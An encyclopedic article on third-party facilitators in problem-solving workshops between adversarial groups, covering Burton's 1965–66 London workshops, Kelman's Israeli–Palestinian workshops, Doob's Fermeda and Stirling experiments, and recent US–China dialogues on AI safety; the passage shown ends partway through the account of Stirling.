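# Third-party facilitators in workshops between adversarial experts

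## What a third-party facilitator does

In international affairs, a third-party facilitator runs private meetings between people from two hostile sides and belongs to neither. The facilitator guides the discussion but cannot decide anything or impose an outcome. The practice dates from the early 1960s, when John Burton, a scholar and former Australian diplomat, began holding workshops for people close to governments in conflict. *Track Two Diplomacy at Sixty* (2021), a short history from the Centre for International Policy Studies in Ottawa, covers the field since then. Facilitators have since worked with Israelis and Palestinians, Northern Irish politicians, retired Indian and Pakistani leaders and, recently, American and Chinese specialists in artificial intelligence.

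Peter Jones, a professor at the University of Ottawa who runs such meetings, describes one that deadlocked because two groups were each waiting for the other to act first. Jones noticed that each group mistakenly thought of its own side's politics as complex and messy and the other side's as orderly, so each assumed that the other was the one free to move. He pointed this out, and the deadlock broke. *International AI safety dialogues* (Guest, Aird and Heide, 2023) retells the story for people who organize meetings on the risks of AI.

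A chair from either group might have made this small remark, but would probably have shared one of the two beliefs. And when one side tells the other "our politics is messier than you think", it sounds like an excuse for not going first.

In 2011 George Shultz, the former US Secretary of State, sponsored a session of Jones's India–Pakistan dialogue on nuclear weapons at the Hoover Institution, a research institute at Stanford. Many of the participants had only recently left very senior posts. In *Foreword for Track Two Diplomacy in Theory and Practice*, Shultz remembers the talk as tough, at times brutal, and productive. He calls the third party's role crucial and often misunderstood.

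### The workshop and what it is not

Such meetings are usually problem-solving workshops, small private gatherings in which unofficial members of rival sides analyze their conflict together instead of bargaining over it. These workshops are the main tool of a field that the psychologist Ronald Fisher called interactive conflict resolution. Rouhana (2000), in *Interactive Conflict Resolution*, adopts Fisher's definition of the field as "small group, problem-solving discussions between unofficial representatives" of identity groups or states in a destructive conflict, facilitated by an "impartial third party of social scientist-practitioners."

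Jones's workshops are small, with six to eight people a side meeting for three to four days at a time, Jones says in an interview for To Save the World's *Episode 534 Track Two Diplomacy*. Participants are supposed to be equals even when their countries are not. Jones's *Track Two Diplomacy in Theory and Practice* lists this equality among the conditions a workshop tries to create, along with a common purpose, a need for each other's cooperation, and rules by which the facilitator steers the talk toward reflection.

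The third party is the disputed part of Fisher's definition. Harold Saunders, an American official who flew on Henry Kissinger's Middle East shuttles and later ran unofficial dialogues, thought the definition too narrow. The chapter *Interactive Conflict Resolution* (Saunders, Diamond and colleagues, 2000) cites the Dartmouth Conference, a dialogue between American and Soviet citizens that began in 1960, and two Sino-American dialogues. Senior participants from each side chaired all three jointly, without an outsider. Saunders also did not want to reserve the work for trained social scientists, because there would never be enough of them. Fisher's definition describes one tradition well, but it doesn't show whether a meeting between rivals needs an outsider.

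Several other activities, including negotiation, can look like a workshop to an outsider. Negotiators have instructions and must return with a text they can defend. Workshop participants have no authority to sign anything, and are meant to leave with a different understanding of the problem and perhaps some ideas for dealing with it.

Mediation is closer to facilitation. The United Nations' *Guidance for Effective Mediation* (2012) defines it as a process in which a third party helps the parties, with their consent, to develop mutually acceptable agreements. Unlike a mediator, who may propose a solution, a facilitator in Burton's tradition only helps the participants build their own from an analysis they have made together. The boundary shifts in practice because, as the UN guidance notes, a mediator's room to make substantive proposals varies and can change over time.

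In arbitration, the third party decides the case, so each side focuses on persuading the arbitrator, which is the opposite of a workshop's purpose.

Organizers have deliberately modeled these workshops on academic conferences. Kelman and Cohen (1976), in *The Problem-Solving Workshop*, proposed academic sponsorship and academic manners as a way to counteract the habits of a conflict, because people who would feel obliged to denounce each other in a ministry may feel obliged to listen in a seminar room. Unlike conference organizers, workshop organizers choose participants partly for who will listen to them afterwards, as well as for what they know.

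### Six jobs, often in one pair of hands

"Third party" can refer to several roles. A funder pays for the dialogue. A convener starts it, chooses the participants and usually raises the money. A host provides the venue. A facilitator guides the discussion, a note-taker records it, and a drafter writes any text the meeting produces. One organization may fill all of these roles or only some. At the 2011 meeting, Shultz was the sponsor, Hoover provided the venue and Jones ran the dialogue. In the Dartmouth Conference, as Saunders and colleagues describe it, institutions on both sides were the conveners, and other institutions sometimes contributed money. The co-moderators set the agenda, enforced the rules, drew out insights and reported to governments when appropriate.

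It helps to separate the jobs of funding, convening, chairing and drafting, because any one of them can cause distrust. The Pugwash Conferences, which brought together scientists from both sides of the Cold War, seem to have lost credibility in the United States because much of their money came from Cyrus Eaton, whom Americans saw as biased toward communism. Fair chairing could not have fixed that. Convening is even more delicate, because whoever chooses the participants settles much of what will be said, and a fair chair cannot add a view that nobody in the room holds. A facilitator who also drafts the closing text has the further power to choose its wording when everyone is tired.

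No professional body regulates facilitators' work. Jones finds no agreed standards for preparing facilitators, most of whom learn through study and a long apprenticeship.

### The facilitator's four tasks

The facilitator's first task is to convene the participants, which can take years. Burton saw no use in inviting officials, whose job was to defend their positions, so he looked for people who were close to power but did not hold it. Similarly, Shultz says participants must be people whom others at home will hear out when they return with something new and controversial. The facilitator also needs an introduction from someone the participants trust. When the American diplomat Joseph Montville gathered Northern Irish politicians in Des Moines, Iowa, in 1991, Paul Arthur, a Catholic professor from Londonderry who had won the trust of senior Protestant party leaders, made the introductions.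 Montville, who contributed to the chapter by Saunders and colleagues, calls such a person an incomparable asset.

Convening goes wrong when the two sides come to discuss different things. That happened at the first official US–China talks on AI, in Geneva in May 2024. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2026), a Washington think tank, the Americans brought technical experts to discuss the most extreme risks, while the Chinese brought foreign policy experts who wanted the United States to lift its export controls. The mismatch is hard to see from the list of agencies. The White House's *Statement from NSC Spokesperson Adrienne Watson on the U.S.-PRC Talks on AI* (2024) lists China's science and industry ministries among those present, and describes the discussion as candid and constructive. Carnegie concludes that the talks failed to deliver meaningful progress. A convener might have caught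 the problem by asking each side beforehand what it wanted from the talks.

**The facilitator sets ground rules.** In a typical set from Saunders and colleagues, participants keep to time limits, answer the point the other person actually made, try to put themselves in the other's place, and do not interrupt. They speak as individuals, not for a government.

A rule like "speak only for yourself" can be much harder for one side to follow, even when it applies to everyone. Guest and colleagues expect Chinese participants in AI dialogues to have closer ties to their government, on average, than American participants, and think this may limit what they can say.

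A third-party facilitator keeps the discussion analytic. People who meet an enemy for the first time usually begin with their grievances. In Saunders's experience, the two sides often cannot look each other in the eye and instead speak mainly to the third party. A chair from one side could not fill this role, because the other side would still be addressing an adversary. The facilitator lets the grievances come out, then gradually moves the group from who is to blame toward what each side needs and what prevents its leaders from giving way.

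When facilitators restate a party's position in general terms, they can leave out what mattered to that party. Herbert Kelman, a Harvard social psychologist who ran Israeli–Palestinian workshops for about 25 years, describes a case from the early 1980s. The Palestinians had said that the Palestine Liberation Organization (PLO), which Israel did not then accept as a negotiating partner, must be recognized as their people's legitimate representative. Kelman's team summarized this as a need to choose one's own leaders and have others accept them. The Palestinians objected that the summary left out the PLO.

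The Palestinians were right to object, and their correction was useful because it showed the Israelis that these reasonable people belonged to the Palestinian mainstream. The next day, when the Palestinians remarked how easy agreement would be with non-Zionists like those in the room, the Israelis similarly corrected them, saying they were loyal Zionists and listing their credentials. Kelman's team had made its error aloud in front of the people it had misdescribed, so they could correct it more easily than if it had first appeared in a written report after everyone had gone home.

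**Intervening at an impasse.** Kelman and Cohen named three ways for a third party to step in, and later handbooks have kept them:

- A *theoretical input* brings in a concept or a finding from outside.
- A *content observation* interprets what people are saying, for instance when two speakers use one word for two things.
- A *process observation* describes what is happening in the group, as Jones did with the messy and orderly politics.

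A facilitator can also have a few participants work separately. Jones suggests that Indian and Pakistani submariners might break a deadlock in the full group, since they both work at sea.

Intervention goes wrong when the facilitator supplies the answers, because participants then have to defend someone else's plan at home. Most of this risk comes from theoretical inputs, such as telling participants in a border dispute workshop how other border disputes ended. For dialogues on AI safety, Guest and colleagues suggest that facilitators could tell participants about technical safety research and about policies that specialists have already proposed, such as licensing the largest training runs. They add that organizers should not assume these policies are desirable, and should leave participants real room to shape the result. They also want facilitators to keep the discussion on safety and away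 from military uses of AI, which tend to make people think in terms of winning and losing. Each piece of advice is sensible on its own, but together they give the facilitator a large say in defining the problem, and a participant who thinks the real problem is export controls may well notice this influence.

### Tracks, confidentiality and transfer

Practitioners sort meetings by how official they are. In 1980, Montville coined the terms Track One for diplomacy between governments and Track Two for everything unofficial. The 2024 Geneva talks were what most writers now call Track I.

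Geneva had also hosted a Track II dialogue the year before. In July and October 2023, people from the American companies OpenAI and Anthropic and the Canadian company Cohere met experts there from Tsinghua University and Chinese state institutions, according to Financial Times reporting described in Il Sole 24 Ore's *Artificial intelligence, secret summit between US and Chinese companies*. The third party was the Shaikh Group, a mediation organization better known for its work in conflict regions, according to Asia Business Daily's *Advanced Technology Hegemony War US-China AI Safety 'Secret Meeting'*. China's own large AI companies did not take part. Although the talks were unofficial, the organizers briefed White House, British and Chinese officials beforehand.

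Track 1.5 lies between Track One and Track Two and mixes officials, present in a private capacity, with outsiders. Jones uses the label more narrowly, for secret talks among people who in effect represent their governments, but admits that the boundaries are not fixed. In Canadian Government Executive, Jones also regrets the word "diplomacy" in "Track Two diplomacy", because the participants do not represent the state and should not try to. Officials share this concern. As Secretary of State, Shultz more than once sent word to a foreign government that Washington had nothing to do with an unofficial initiative.

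Most of these meetings need a promise of discretion. Under the Chatham House Rule, the best-known form, participants may use what they hear but may not reveal who said it or who was there. In the dialogues that Saunders describes, participants usually go further and agree that nobody will speak publicly about the substance unless everyone consents. Both promises are meant to protect participants from the public at home, not to keep their names from governments. Guest and colleagues think that hiding names from governments is neither possible nor desirable.

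Discretion helps participants talk freely, but their ideas are also supposed to reach governments or the public, a process the field calls transfer. In Rouhana's account, participants have to learn something, retain it once they are home, and then use it in what they say and do, and any of these steps can fail. Rouhana and Kelman ran a workshop in which the same influential Israelis and Palestinians met over several years. At each meeting there were signs that participants could not always apply earlier insights to new events, above all when relations between the two sides were bad. Those who do remember may keep quiet for fear that their own side will accuse them of siding with the enemy, or they may qualify the idea so heavily that little of it is left.

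At the Des Moines workshop, Protestant and Catholic politicians agreed in two and a half days that Northern Ireland should have a bill of rights. Three of them returned to the official talks in Belfast, joined the subcommittee on the subject and reported agreement there, and in 1992 the British government accepted the idea in principle. This account is the organizer's own, though Montville also quotes a letter in which a Unionist leader credits the "Iowa experience", and notes that it built on ten years of earlier work. Jones (2026), in *The impact of Track Two diplomacy on international agreements*, concludes that these dialogues rarely lead directly to an official agreement, and more often open a channel of communication or give the parties room to consider new ideas. Kelman claimed that his workshops helped to prepare the Oslo accords of 1993 between Israel and the PLO, but there is no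 clear empirical evidence for this, as his own collaborator Rouhana writes.

### Three levels of interaction

Facilitators also differ in what they want people to talk about. Rouhana's survey of the literature found three levels of discussion. At the intrapsychic level, within the person, participants face their own fear, anger and old injuries, and the aim may be healing or forgiveness. At the interpersonal level, they look at how they are treating each other in the room, including stereotypes, misread motives and careless phrases. At the intergroup level, they examine the conflict between their two societies, including what each would need from a settlement and what constrains its leaders. Trust and good manners matter at this level too, but only as a means of examining the conflict.

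The classic workshop works at the intergroup level, and meetings of experts mostly do the same. Participants attend because they understand their own country's policy or technology, and they expect political analysis. Rouhana observes that people with that expectation may find a shift to another level improper, and may say so. A retired general, for example, might object to a question about childhood. Jones's remark about messy and orderly politics worked partly because it stayed at the intergroup level. It concerned how two political systems looked from outside and did not require anyone to make a personal admission.

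Facilitators differ on how much room to give emotion. Saunders's ground rules ask participants to speak from the heart as well as the mind, and some practitioners working in Kelman's framework give personal stories and emotion a much larger place than Kelman did. That may well be right for neighbors who have lost relatives in the conflict, but two machine-learning researchers from Beijing and San Francisco are unlikely to have that kind of injury to work through.

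### Impartial but not neutral

Impartiality means treating the sides fairly and equally in the process, while neutrality means having no view on, or no stake in, the matter they are discussing. Under United Nations guidance, mediators should be impartial, which the guidance explicitly distinguishes from being neutral. Jones advises facilitators to be impartial but not neutral, treating participants fairly and expressing any strong views they hold. Guest and colleagues pass this advice on to the organizers of AI dialogues. The cases, from Burton's workshops to the AI dialogues, will test whether both sides still believe the facilitator is fair after hearing those views.

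## Burton's and Kelman's workshops: how the method works

### London, 1965–66

John Burton held his first workshop partly to settle an academic argument. Burton, by then at University College London, believed that states in conflict often misread each other, and that new information at the right point could change what they did. Skeptical colleagues challenged him to show that these ideas worked where diplomacy had failed. An early suggestion was the Arab–Israeli conflict, but Burton had contacts in Indonesia and chose *Konfrontasi* instead. This was Indonesia's low-level but bitter campaign against the new state of Malaysia, which had taken in the northern Borneo territories of Sabah and Sarawak.

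Burton planned a single week of talks in December 1965 with people from Indonesia, Malaysia and Singapore. The conflict scholar Christopher Mitchell, who has written a short history of these early workshops, says the organizers worked out the procedure as they went along. At the end of the week, the organizers let the participants decide whether to ask for another meeting, and the series ran until May 1966.

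The participants were closer to their governments than the word "unofficial" suggests. The catalogue of Burton's papers lists a confidential report on the December meeting, *Analysis of Conflict Conference (Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore)* (1966), and describes the participants as representatives of the three governments. The report contains a schedule of undertakings for each government. Rouhana writes that in Burton's original model, decision makers would choose the participants, who would find a solution and take it back to them. Ideas can then reach decision makers easily, but participants may be reluctant to propose ideas that would surprise the people who chose them.

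Burton sat with a panel of academics from University College, the London School of Economics, the Tavistock Institute (which studied how people work together in groups and firms) and the CIBA Foundation (which lent its offices). The panel included Roger Fisher, a Harvard lawyer who later co-wrote the negotiation handbook *Getting to Yes*, and Fred Emery, an Australian social scientist at the Tavistock. Emery's *The Rationalization of Conflict* (1966) describes what the panel tried to do and what it got wrong.

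The panel's first job was to keep participants exploring the conflict together even when they were ambivalent about attending. If the participants wanted to quarrel, the academics were supposed to listen without showing alarm, because Emery thought outbursts passed sooner when no outsider rushed to interpret them. If the participants seemed willing to discuss something on which they had no prepared public position, the academics could help more actively, though in smaller steps than they would have liked. The panel also helped the participants form a theory of the conflict, an account of what it was objectively about that they all accepted as true. The group could then use this theory as a framework for seeking solutions, although in practice it kept moving back and forth between the stages.

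Emery's notes record breaches of all the panel's principles for conducting the search. Too many social scientists came to the first meetings, and they performed for each other. Some wanted to make communal tensions a basic part of the theory, which led to one very angry scene. One tried to speed up the discussion by having each side list its payoffs, as in bargaining, but the participants firmly refused. Others immediately raised Sabah and Sarawak, and the participants fell back on defending their governments' public statements.

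The talks made progress when the subject changed to the British Strategic Reserve, a force based in Singapore and Malaya. The panel had planned for such a detour, which Emery calls a search for a fulcrum. A fulcrum is a subject close to the main dispute on which the sides' interests converge more than on the dispute itself. Emery reports that after working on the British forces, the participants had little difficulty agreeing on a solution for Sabah and Sarawak as well.

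By May 1966 leaders of the three countries were officially negotiating an end to *Konfrontasi*, and Mitchell sees strong evidence that ideas and drafts from London contributed. They may have, but in March General Suharto had taken effective power in Indonesia from President Sukarno, who had launched the campaign, and such a large change might well have led to talks anyway.

Emery also worried about his own loyalties, since Australia had interests in the region. He concluded that a facilitator can accept an obligation only to a community that includes every side. That community should be one level above the parties, because an obligation to mankind at large is too abstract to guide anyone. In this case it was Maphilindo, a regional grouping that the parties had identified earlier. Emery would help them reach the best solution for the region and then, if it hurt Australia, feel free to contest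 it as an Australian. He admitted that he had not fully thought this out. His answer is an early attempt to explain how a facilitator with a stake in the outcome can be fair, and it works only if the participants believe that he will set that stake aside until the work is over.

### What "controlled communication" meant

Burton called the method "controlled communication". The panel controlled how participants talked but left the conclusions to them. It steered them away from posturing and repeating official bargaining positions, and toward jointly analyzing a problem they shared.

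Much of the method came from social work. Burton had been reading manuals for caseworkers, which taught them to support clients without condemning them and to help them find their own answers instead of prescribing a cure. He called a public lecture on the workshops "The Analysis of Conflict by Case Work". He also took from mathematicians a distinction between puzzles, which existing tools can solve, and problems, which someone first has to describe in a new way. Burton thought diplomats were treating problems as puzzles.

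The January after the first meeting, Burton wrote a paper about it, *A case study in the application of international theory* (Burton, 1966). The title reflects the organizers' own stake in the success of a theory. Emery thought this could be dangerous because a social scientist who serves only the discipline will neither adapt the theory to the conflict nor be listened to by the people who have to live with it.

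Burton later built a larger theory around the method, in which all people share basic needs, such as identity and security, and deep conflicts arise when those needs go unmet. If so, essentially the same workshop should suit people of every culture. Väyrynen (1995), in *Sharing reality*, objects that needs and identities are products of a society, and that a workshop is better understood as an attempt to find a reality the two sides can share. On that view, a panel of Western academics who think they are uncovering universal needs may be bringing in needs from their own society.

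### Kelman's participants

Herbert Kelman first took part in the method as a member of Burton's next panel, for a workshop with Greek and Turkish Cypriots in London in autumn 1966. Kelman and his associates began their Israeli–Palestinian workshops in 1971, according to *A Social-Psychological Approach To Conflict Resolution* (Demirdöğen, 2011).

Kelman kept Burton's distinction between settling a conflict and resolving it. In *Conflict Resolution and Reconciliation*, he describes a settlement as an agreement that meets each side's interests as far as its power allows, and a resolution as one that the sides work out together and that addresses the needs and fears behind their demands. His workshops therefore did not begin with bargaining, where the stronger side would expect to do better.

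*Disarming identities* (Müller-Klestil, 2009), a doctoral thesis, gives the most detailed description of the procedure. Müller-Klestil took part in the 1999 workshop and then studied notes from other workshops going back to 1982. Kelman ran these workshops as part of a Harvard course on international conflict, so they involved many more students than a purely political meeting would.

Kelman's team found most participants through personal contacts and recommendations from past participants. Like Burton, they wanted people who were close to power but did not hold it, ideally those who had held office or were likely to hold it soon. Participants included members of parliament, party figures, former officers, journalists and scholars who advised their leaders. Some were advanced graduate students planning a political career, whom Demirdöğen calls "preinfluentials".

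Besides seeking people who were listened to at home, the team looked for a range of opinion within each side's political mainstream. An idea that both a hawk and a dove from one side can accept has a better chance at home than one that only doves have heard. The team did not fully get this range because most people willing to meet the other side, especially before the Oslo accords of 1993, were moderates, and many were close to the peace camp. A workshop could therefore go well without showing that the hard-liners who had stayed away would accept the same ideas.

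### Before the weekend

Each side first met separately with the third party for about three hours. Participants got to know the facilitators and students, as well as the rest of their own group, some of whom they might never have met. The facilitators explained the ground rules, and the participants set out their view of the conflict. Most people bring an opening speech to such a meeting, and here they could give it to an audience that had no reason to answer it.

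The workshop itself lasted a weekend, with ten sessions of about an hour and a half. It usually brought together four Israelis and four Palestinians. The third party had eight members at the table. Two to four were senior facilitators who stayed throughout, and the rest were students who took turns. Half the people at the table were therefore outsiders, which might have worried Emery after his experience with the London panel. Demirdöğen reports that Kelman's workshops more generally had three to six participants a side, and describes the facilitators as social scientists who knew about international conflict, group behavior and the Middle East.

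Besides encouraging good manners, the university setting helped politicians explain their attendance to people at home, because they could say they had gone to a seminar at Harvard. Kelman still told participants that the workshop was neither an academic seminar nor a place for speeches.

### The ground rules

Kelman's rules resemble those of other dialogues. The reasons for the rules matter more than their wording, because a facilitator who knows why a rule exists can tell when it is failing. Emery had already explained the reasons for some of the rules in 1966.

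- *Nobody may attribute a remark to a participant outside the room.* Public positions attract supporters who are hard to move afterwards. A politician whom others see questioning such a position also gives opponents an opening.
- *There are no observers.* Everyone present belongs to one of the sides or to the third party, and the same rules bind them all. People with an audience tend to speak to it.
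- *Participants discuss causes, and leave aside who is right.* Kelman wanted them to see how their own interaction helps to keep the conflict going. They cannot do that while each side is defending itself against blame.
- *Nobody has to reach an agreement.* Emery had found that people who must make a decision together discuss only what seems likely to contribute to it. They drop the "mere possibilities", which are what a workshop is for.
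- *The sides are equal in the room.* Each side's needs and fears receive the same weight, whatever its power or moral standing outside.
- *The third party does not offer solutions.* Kelman assumed that people commit themselves more readily to ideas that they have worked out with each other.

The rule that both sides' fears get equal weight is the hardest of these to defend. A Palestinian living under occupation could fairly say that it already favors the occupier, and mediators in Central America later faced the same difficulty with parties of very unequal power. Kelman defended the rule only within the workshop. He argued that a solution that ignores the stronger side's fears will not get that side's consent, so the group has to understand those fears whether or not they deserve equal weight.

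The confidentiality rule was also less simple in practice than on paper. Kelman wrote that the discussions had no audience and no record. Yet in the class workshops, students who were not at the table watched through a one-way mirror, and pairs of them took notes in half-hour shifts, as close to word for word as they could. The participants knew this and had met the students beforehand, and their concern for confidentiality had ruled out a recording. But the notes survived, and years later Müller-Klestil analyzed them in a published thesis. In practice, the participants had only a promise that nobody would connect their names to their words.

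### The order of the agenda

Müller-Klestil reconstructs the weekend as follows.

| When | What the participants do |
|---|---|
| Friday | Meet, hear the ground rules again and name the main issues in the conflict |
| Saturday morning | Set out their own side's needs and fears; the others may ask only for clarification |
| Saturday, late morning to afternoon | Describe the other side's needs and fears, to show that they have understood them |
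| Saturday afternoon to Sunday morning | Work together on what a solution could look like, and on what each side could do for the other |
| Sunday, morning to afternoon | Discuss the political and psychological constraints on those ideas |
| Sunday afternoon | Look for ways around the constraints, and close |

Participants discuss their needs first because incompatible demands may rest on compatible motives. Suppose both sides claim the same hill, one because it fears artillery on the summit and the other because its dead are buried there. Dividing the hill will not satisfy both sides, but keeping weapons off it and opening the cemetery to visitors might. The participants cannot find that solution until each side has said why it wants the hill.

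Facilitators learn from the restatement who has been listening, and participants find it the most difficult exercise. In a long conflict, each side tends to see itself as innocent and the other as the aggressor, a pattern psychologists call mirror images. An Israeli explaining Palestinian fears well enough for Palestinians to accept the explanation has to set that view aside for a few minutes.

Facilitators deliberately leave discussion of political constraints until late in the workshop. "My prime minister would never accept that" is often true, but if someone says it on Saturday morning, the group can drop an idea before anyone has understood it. By Sunday the group has an idea worth keeping, and can ask what the prime minister would need in order to accept it. Kelman often hoped for small steps of mutual reassurance, such as an acknowledgment, a symbolic gesture or a confidence-building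 measure, which would make it less frightening to start negotiating.

A group can complete this agenda and still be stuck. In the 1999 workshop, Müller-Klestil was surprised that Israelis and Palestinians largely agreed on what a settlement should look like, yet neither side accepted that the other was offering anything substantial. Each was convinced that "we have given you everything and you have given us nothing." Müller-Klestil concluded that the obstacle was national identity, which listing needs and fears had not fully revealed. The participants may also have been right about their politics. Six years after Oslo, both sides had seen plenty of concessions that changed little.

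### Three kinds of intervention

For most of the weekend, the facilitators keep time, summarize and enforce the rules. When the discussion goes wrong, they can use what Kelman and Cohen called process observations, content observations and theoretical inputs. All three let the facilitators add to the analysis without judging the claims.

In this invented exchange, an Israeli lawyer and a Palestinian lawyer are arguing about a checkpoint. Under an interim agreement, the checkpoint will close when "security arrangements are complete". The Palestinian says they are complete, because the joint police posts required by the annex have opened. The Israeli cites another paragraph, which requires the arrangements to be "effective", and lists two recent attacks. The Palestinian replies that the annex takes precedence. Others join in, citing clause numbers.

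The facilitator lets this run for a while, as Emery would have advised, and then makes a process observation: for the past fifteen minutes everyone has spoken to the head of the table, as if a judge were sitting there, and whenever one side has granted a small point, the other has written it down. The facilitator asks whether anything like this happens between the two governments. A former Israeli official laughs and says that her old ministry kept a file of the other side's concessions. A Palestinian says that his side keeps one too, which is why nobody concedes anything. Because the facilitator asked about the governments and didn't just comment on the participants' manners, both sides now have an example of their conflict that they can examine without deciding who is right about the annex.

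The facilitator then makes a content observation, that people seem to be using "complete" in two ways. The Palestinians mean that someone has finished a list of tasks, and the Israelis mean that the attacks have stopped. The facilitator asks what each side would fear if the other's meaning prevailed. The Israelis say that they might close the checkpoint, suffer an attack the following week and face an outcry if they reopened it. The Palestinians say that any one man with a bomb could keep the checkpoint open forever.

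An Israeli then objects that the other side would see a closure as weakness anyway. The facilitator answers with a theoretical input, that people tend to attribute an enemy's hostile acts to its character and its friendly acts to circumstances. Demirdöğen lists this tendency among the reasons why images of an enemy persist despite evidence against them. The facilitator asks how each public would explain a closure. A Palestinian admits that people in his town would say the Americans had forced it. An Israeli says that her neighbors would see a month without attacks as a pause to rearm. The facilitator leaves the group to work out what a closure or a quiet month would have to look like for the other side to believe in it, a question nobody had brought to the meeting.

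The quarrel could easily have gone differently if the facilitator had intervened at other times. A first remark after two minutes would have made the lawyers feel scolded, and the theory would have sounded like a lecture if it had come first. The kinds of intervention are simple to learn, but timing them is harder, and Emery's only guide was to follow what the participants seemed willing to do.

### From a weekend to three years

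Until 1990, each of Kelman's Israeli–Palestinian workshops was self-contained. In the chapter by Saunders and colleagues, Kelman recalls that participants in the 1970s and 1980s spent much of the meeting testing whether the people on the other side were sincere, and then whether they represented anyone at home. At one weekend workshop, testing sincerity took about a day, and the next group had to start from the beginning.

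In November 1990 Kelman and Nadim Rouhana began their continuing workshop, which brought the same participants back at intervals until August 1993. Kelman was a Jewish refugee from Vienna and Rouhana is a Palestinian citizen of Israel, so the facilitators had visible ties to both sides and did not claim to be detached from the conflict.

Between meetings of a continuing workshop, participants can try out ideas on colleagues at home and bring back their objections, which a one-time group can only guess at. Saunders, who preferred open-ended series for his own dialogues, adds that a standing group can work through events together as they happen. Kelman and Rouhana's group had many to work through, including the opening of official peace talks in Madrid in 1991. The group had to consider how to get the two sides to the table, as workshops usually do before negotiations, and look for alternatives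 where the negotiators were stuck, as workshops usually do during them.

The continuing workshop reached fewer people for the effort than separate workshops did. Saunders estimates that the Israeli–Palestinian workshops produced 300 to 400 alumni over two decades, many of whom later held significant positions. Only a long run of separate groups could have done that. Organizers who spend three years with one small group are assuming that working in depth matters more than reaching many people, and that the members will still have influence at the end.

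A second continuing group, the Joint Working Group on Israeli–Palestinian Relations, started in 1994. Its members were to publish joint papers on questions that the Oslo negotiators had put off, such as the Palestinian refugees' right of return. A paper can reach more people than a participant's account of a conversation. But having to sign a text together puts participants under some of the pressure that Emery wanted to keep out of the room, and they may stop exploring ideas that they could never publish.

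### What facilitators actually do

Rouhana helped run the most ambitious of these workshops and has also been one of the field's sharper critics. In his view, published accounts describe how organizers choose participants and prepare a meeting, but give little detail about the meeting itself. It is often unclear what tools the third party used, how forcefully it directed the discussion, or even what it invited participants to do. As a result, people use the term "problem-solving workshop" for activities that differ fundamentally. Rouhana wants practitioners to describe their workshops in enough detail for others to reproduce them. Without that detail, nobody can test whether a given technique produces a given result.

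*Third Party Consultation as a Method of Intergroup Conflict Resolution*, a 1983 review of studies, had already made this complaint. It called the underlying theory rudimentary and the supporting research not rigorous enough, but found the range of applications promising.

Saunders responded for the practitioners in the same volume as Rouhana. He considers the approach systematic but its practice an art that depends on the moderator's ability to draw people out. He also thinks policy makers need to know something simpler than scholars do, which is whether a dialogue adds to the overall capacity to make peace. To show what happens in the room, Saunders asked five colleagues to describe an important moment from their own work, and Kelman's story about the PLO was one of the replies. Saunders concedes that such moments do not always show how a group develops over time. The facilitators also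 chose which moments to describe, so failed sessions are probably underrepresented.

Müller-Klestil's thesis partly meets Rouhana's request, since another team could copy its timetable. It covers the facilitators' behavior in much less detail. The final scheme for coding the notes has 22 categories for how participants use identity, such as stereotyping the other side or admitting responsibility, but none for what a facilitator said or what followed. That was reasonable for a study of national identity. But the student notes covered whole weekends from many years, and a researcher could have used them to find out how often Kelman's team intervened, in which of the three ways, and whether the conversation changed afterwards.

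Confidentiality does not excuse the gap either. Emery spoke about the London meetings in June 1966, when they had just ended and their content was still secret. He said as little as possible about what the Indonesians, Malaysians and Singaporeans had discussed, but he did report that the academics had shown off, pushed too hard and provoked an argument.

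## Fermeda and Stirling: deadlock and harm in the workshop

In Kelman's workshops, participants discussed their feelings only where that helped to explain the conflict. Leonard Doob, a psychologist at Yale, wanted to begin with feelings. In 1966 he proposed trying sensitivity training, a group exercise in which people learn how they affect one another, on an international conflict. He regarded this as something of a "wild idea", according to du Pisani's *A Critical Evaluation of Conflict Resolution Techniques* (1988), a thesis that compares Doob's workshops with Burton's.

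Doob and William Foltz, a political scientist at Yale, tried the idea twice. The workshop at Fermeda in 1969 ended in deadlock, and the one at Stirling in 1972 led to a public dispute over whether it had harmed its participants.

### Fermeda, 1969

When Somalia became independent in 1960, many Somalis lived outside its borders. Somalia wanted to unite them, which would have meant taking the Ogaden and the Haud from Ethiopia and the northeast from Kenya. Somali herders grazed their cattle in these areas, and fighting sometimes broke out there. Somalia also hoped to absorb French Somaliland, whose future mattered to Ethiopia because the railway from Addis Ababa reached the sea there, at Djibouti.

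Doob's team had to cancel a workshop planned for 1968 when the Somali government withdrew its consent. In August 1969, eighteen people, six from each country, met for two weeks at the Hotel Fermeda in the Italian Alps. They were academics and civil servants whose work had nothing to do with foreign policy. Such people have no official position to defend, but they are less likely than Burton's or Kelman's participants to get an idea to a minister.

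*The Fermeda workshop* (Doob, Foltz and Stevens, 1969) presented the meeting as a different approach to border conflicts. The difference was the T-group (the T stands for training), which has a trainer but no agenda. Its members talk about what is happening among them, including how they feel about each other, and so learn how a group comes to trust people or exclude them. If a Kenyan keeps interrupting an Ethiopian, the group discusses the interruptions rather than Kenya. American companies used T-groups to train managers. Harvard's business school reprinted another early account of Fermeda, *A problem-solving workshop on border conflicts in eastern Africa* (1970).

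The participants split into two T-groups, each with members from all three countries. They spent the early sessions on their relations with one another and then turned to the borders, and each group worked out a proposal. The organizers then brought everyone together in a general assembly to find a joint solution, but the assembly could not agree on one.

Several of the organizers' choices probably contributed to the deadlock. Participants had come to trust the others in their T-group over days of talking together, but in the assembly they had to trust the other group too. Each group also arrived with its own finished proposal, so the assembly began with two rival texts. A Somali who had made a concession in front of two compatriots now had to repeat it in front of five.

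Each country had the same number of participants, but Ethiopia and Kenya were both resisting Somali claims, so the Somalis were outnumbered two to one on the main question in every session. Organizers who count delegations can easily miss this imbalance, and it could happen again in any meeting where two of three countries are allies.

The organizers also asked the assembly for a decision just when the two groups needed to explore each other's ideas. Emery had wanted to avoid that pressure. Kelman and Cohen later warned against turning a workshop into a "cultural island", where people become friends by forgetting that they belong to communities in conflict. The assembly may simply have reminded everyone that they belonged to such communities.

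A better design might also have failed. Eighteen people without authority were never likely to settle the Ogaden dispute in two weeks, and Ethiopia and Somalia went to war over it in 1977. The organizers did publish criticism of their method, by the Ethiopian Andreas Eshete, in their own book about the workshop.

### Stirling, 1972

In August 1972, fifty-six Catholics and Protestants from Belfast traveled to Stirling in Scotland for a workshop of about ten days. That year was the deadliest of the Troubles, the conflict over whether Northern Ireland should stay in the United Kingdom. The participants were local leaders, not major politicians. Doob and Foltz wrote that they had never dreamed a workshop could resolve the conflict. They hoped that people who understood their own reactions to pressure would act differently at home.

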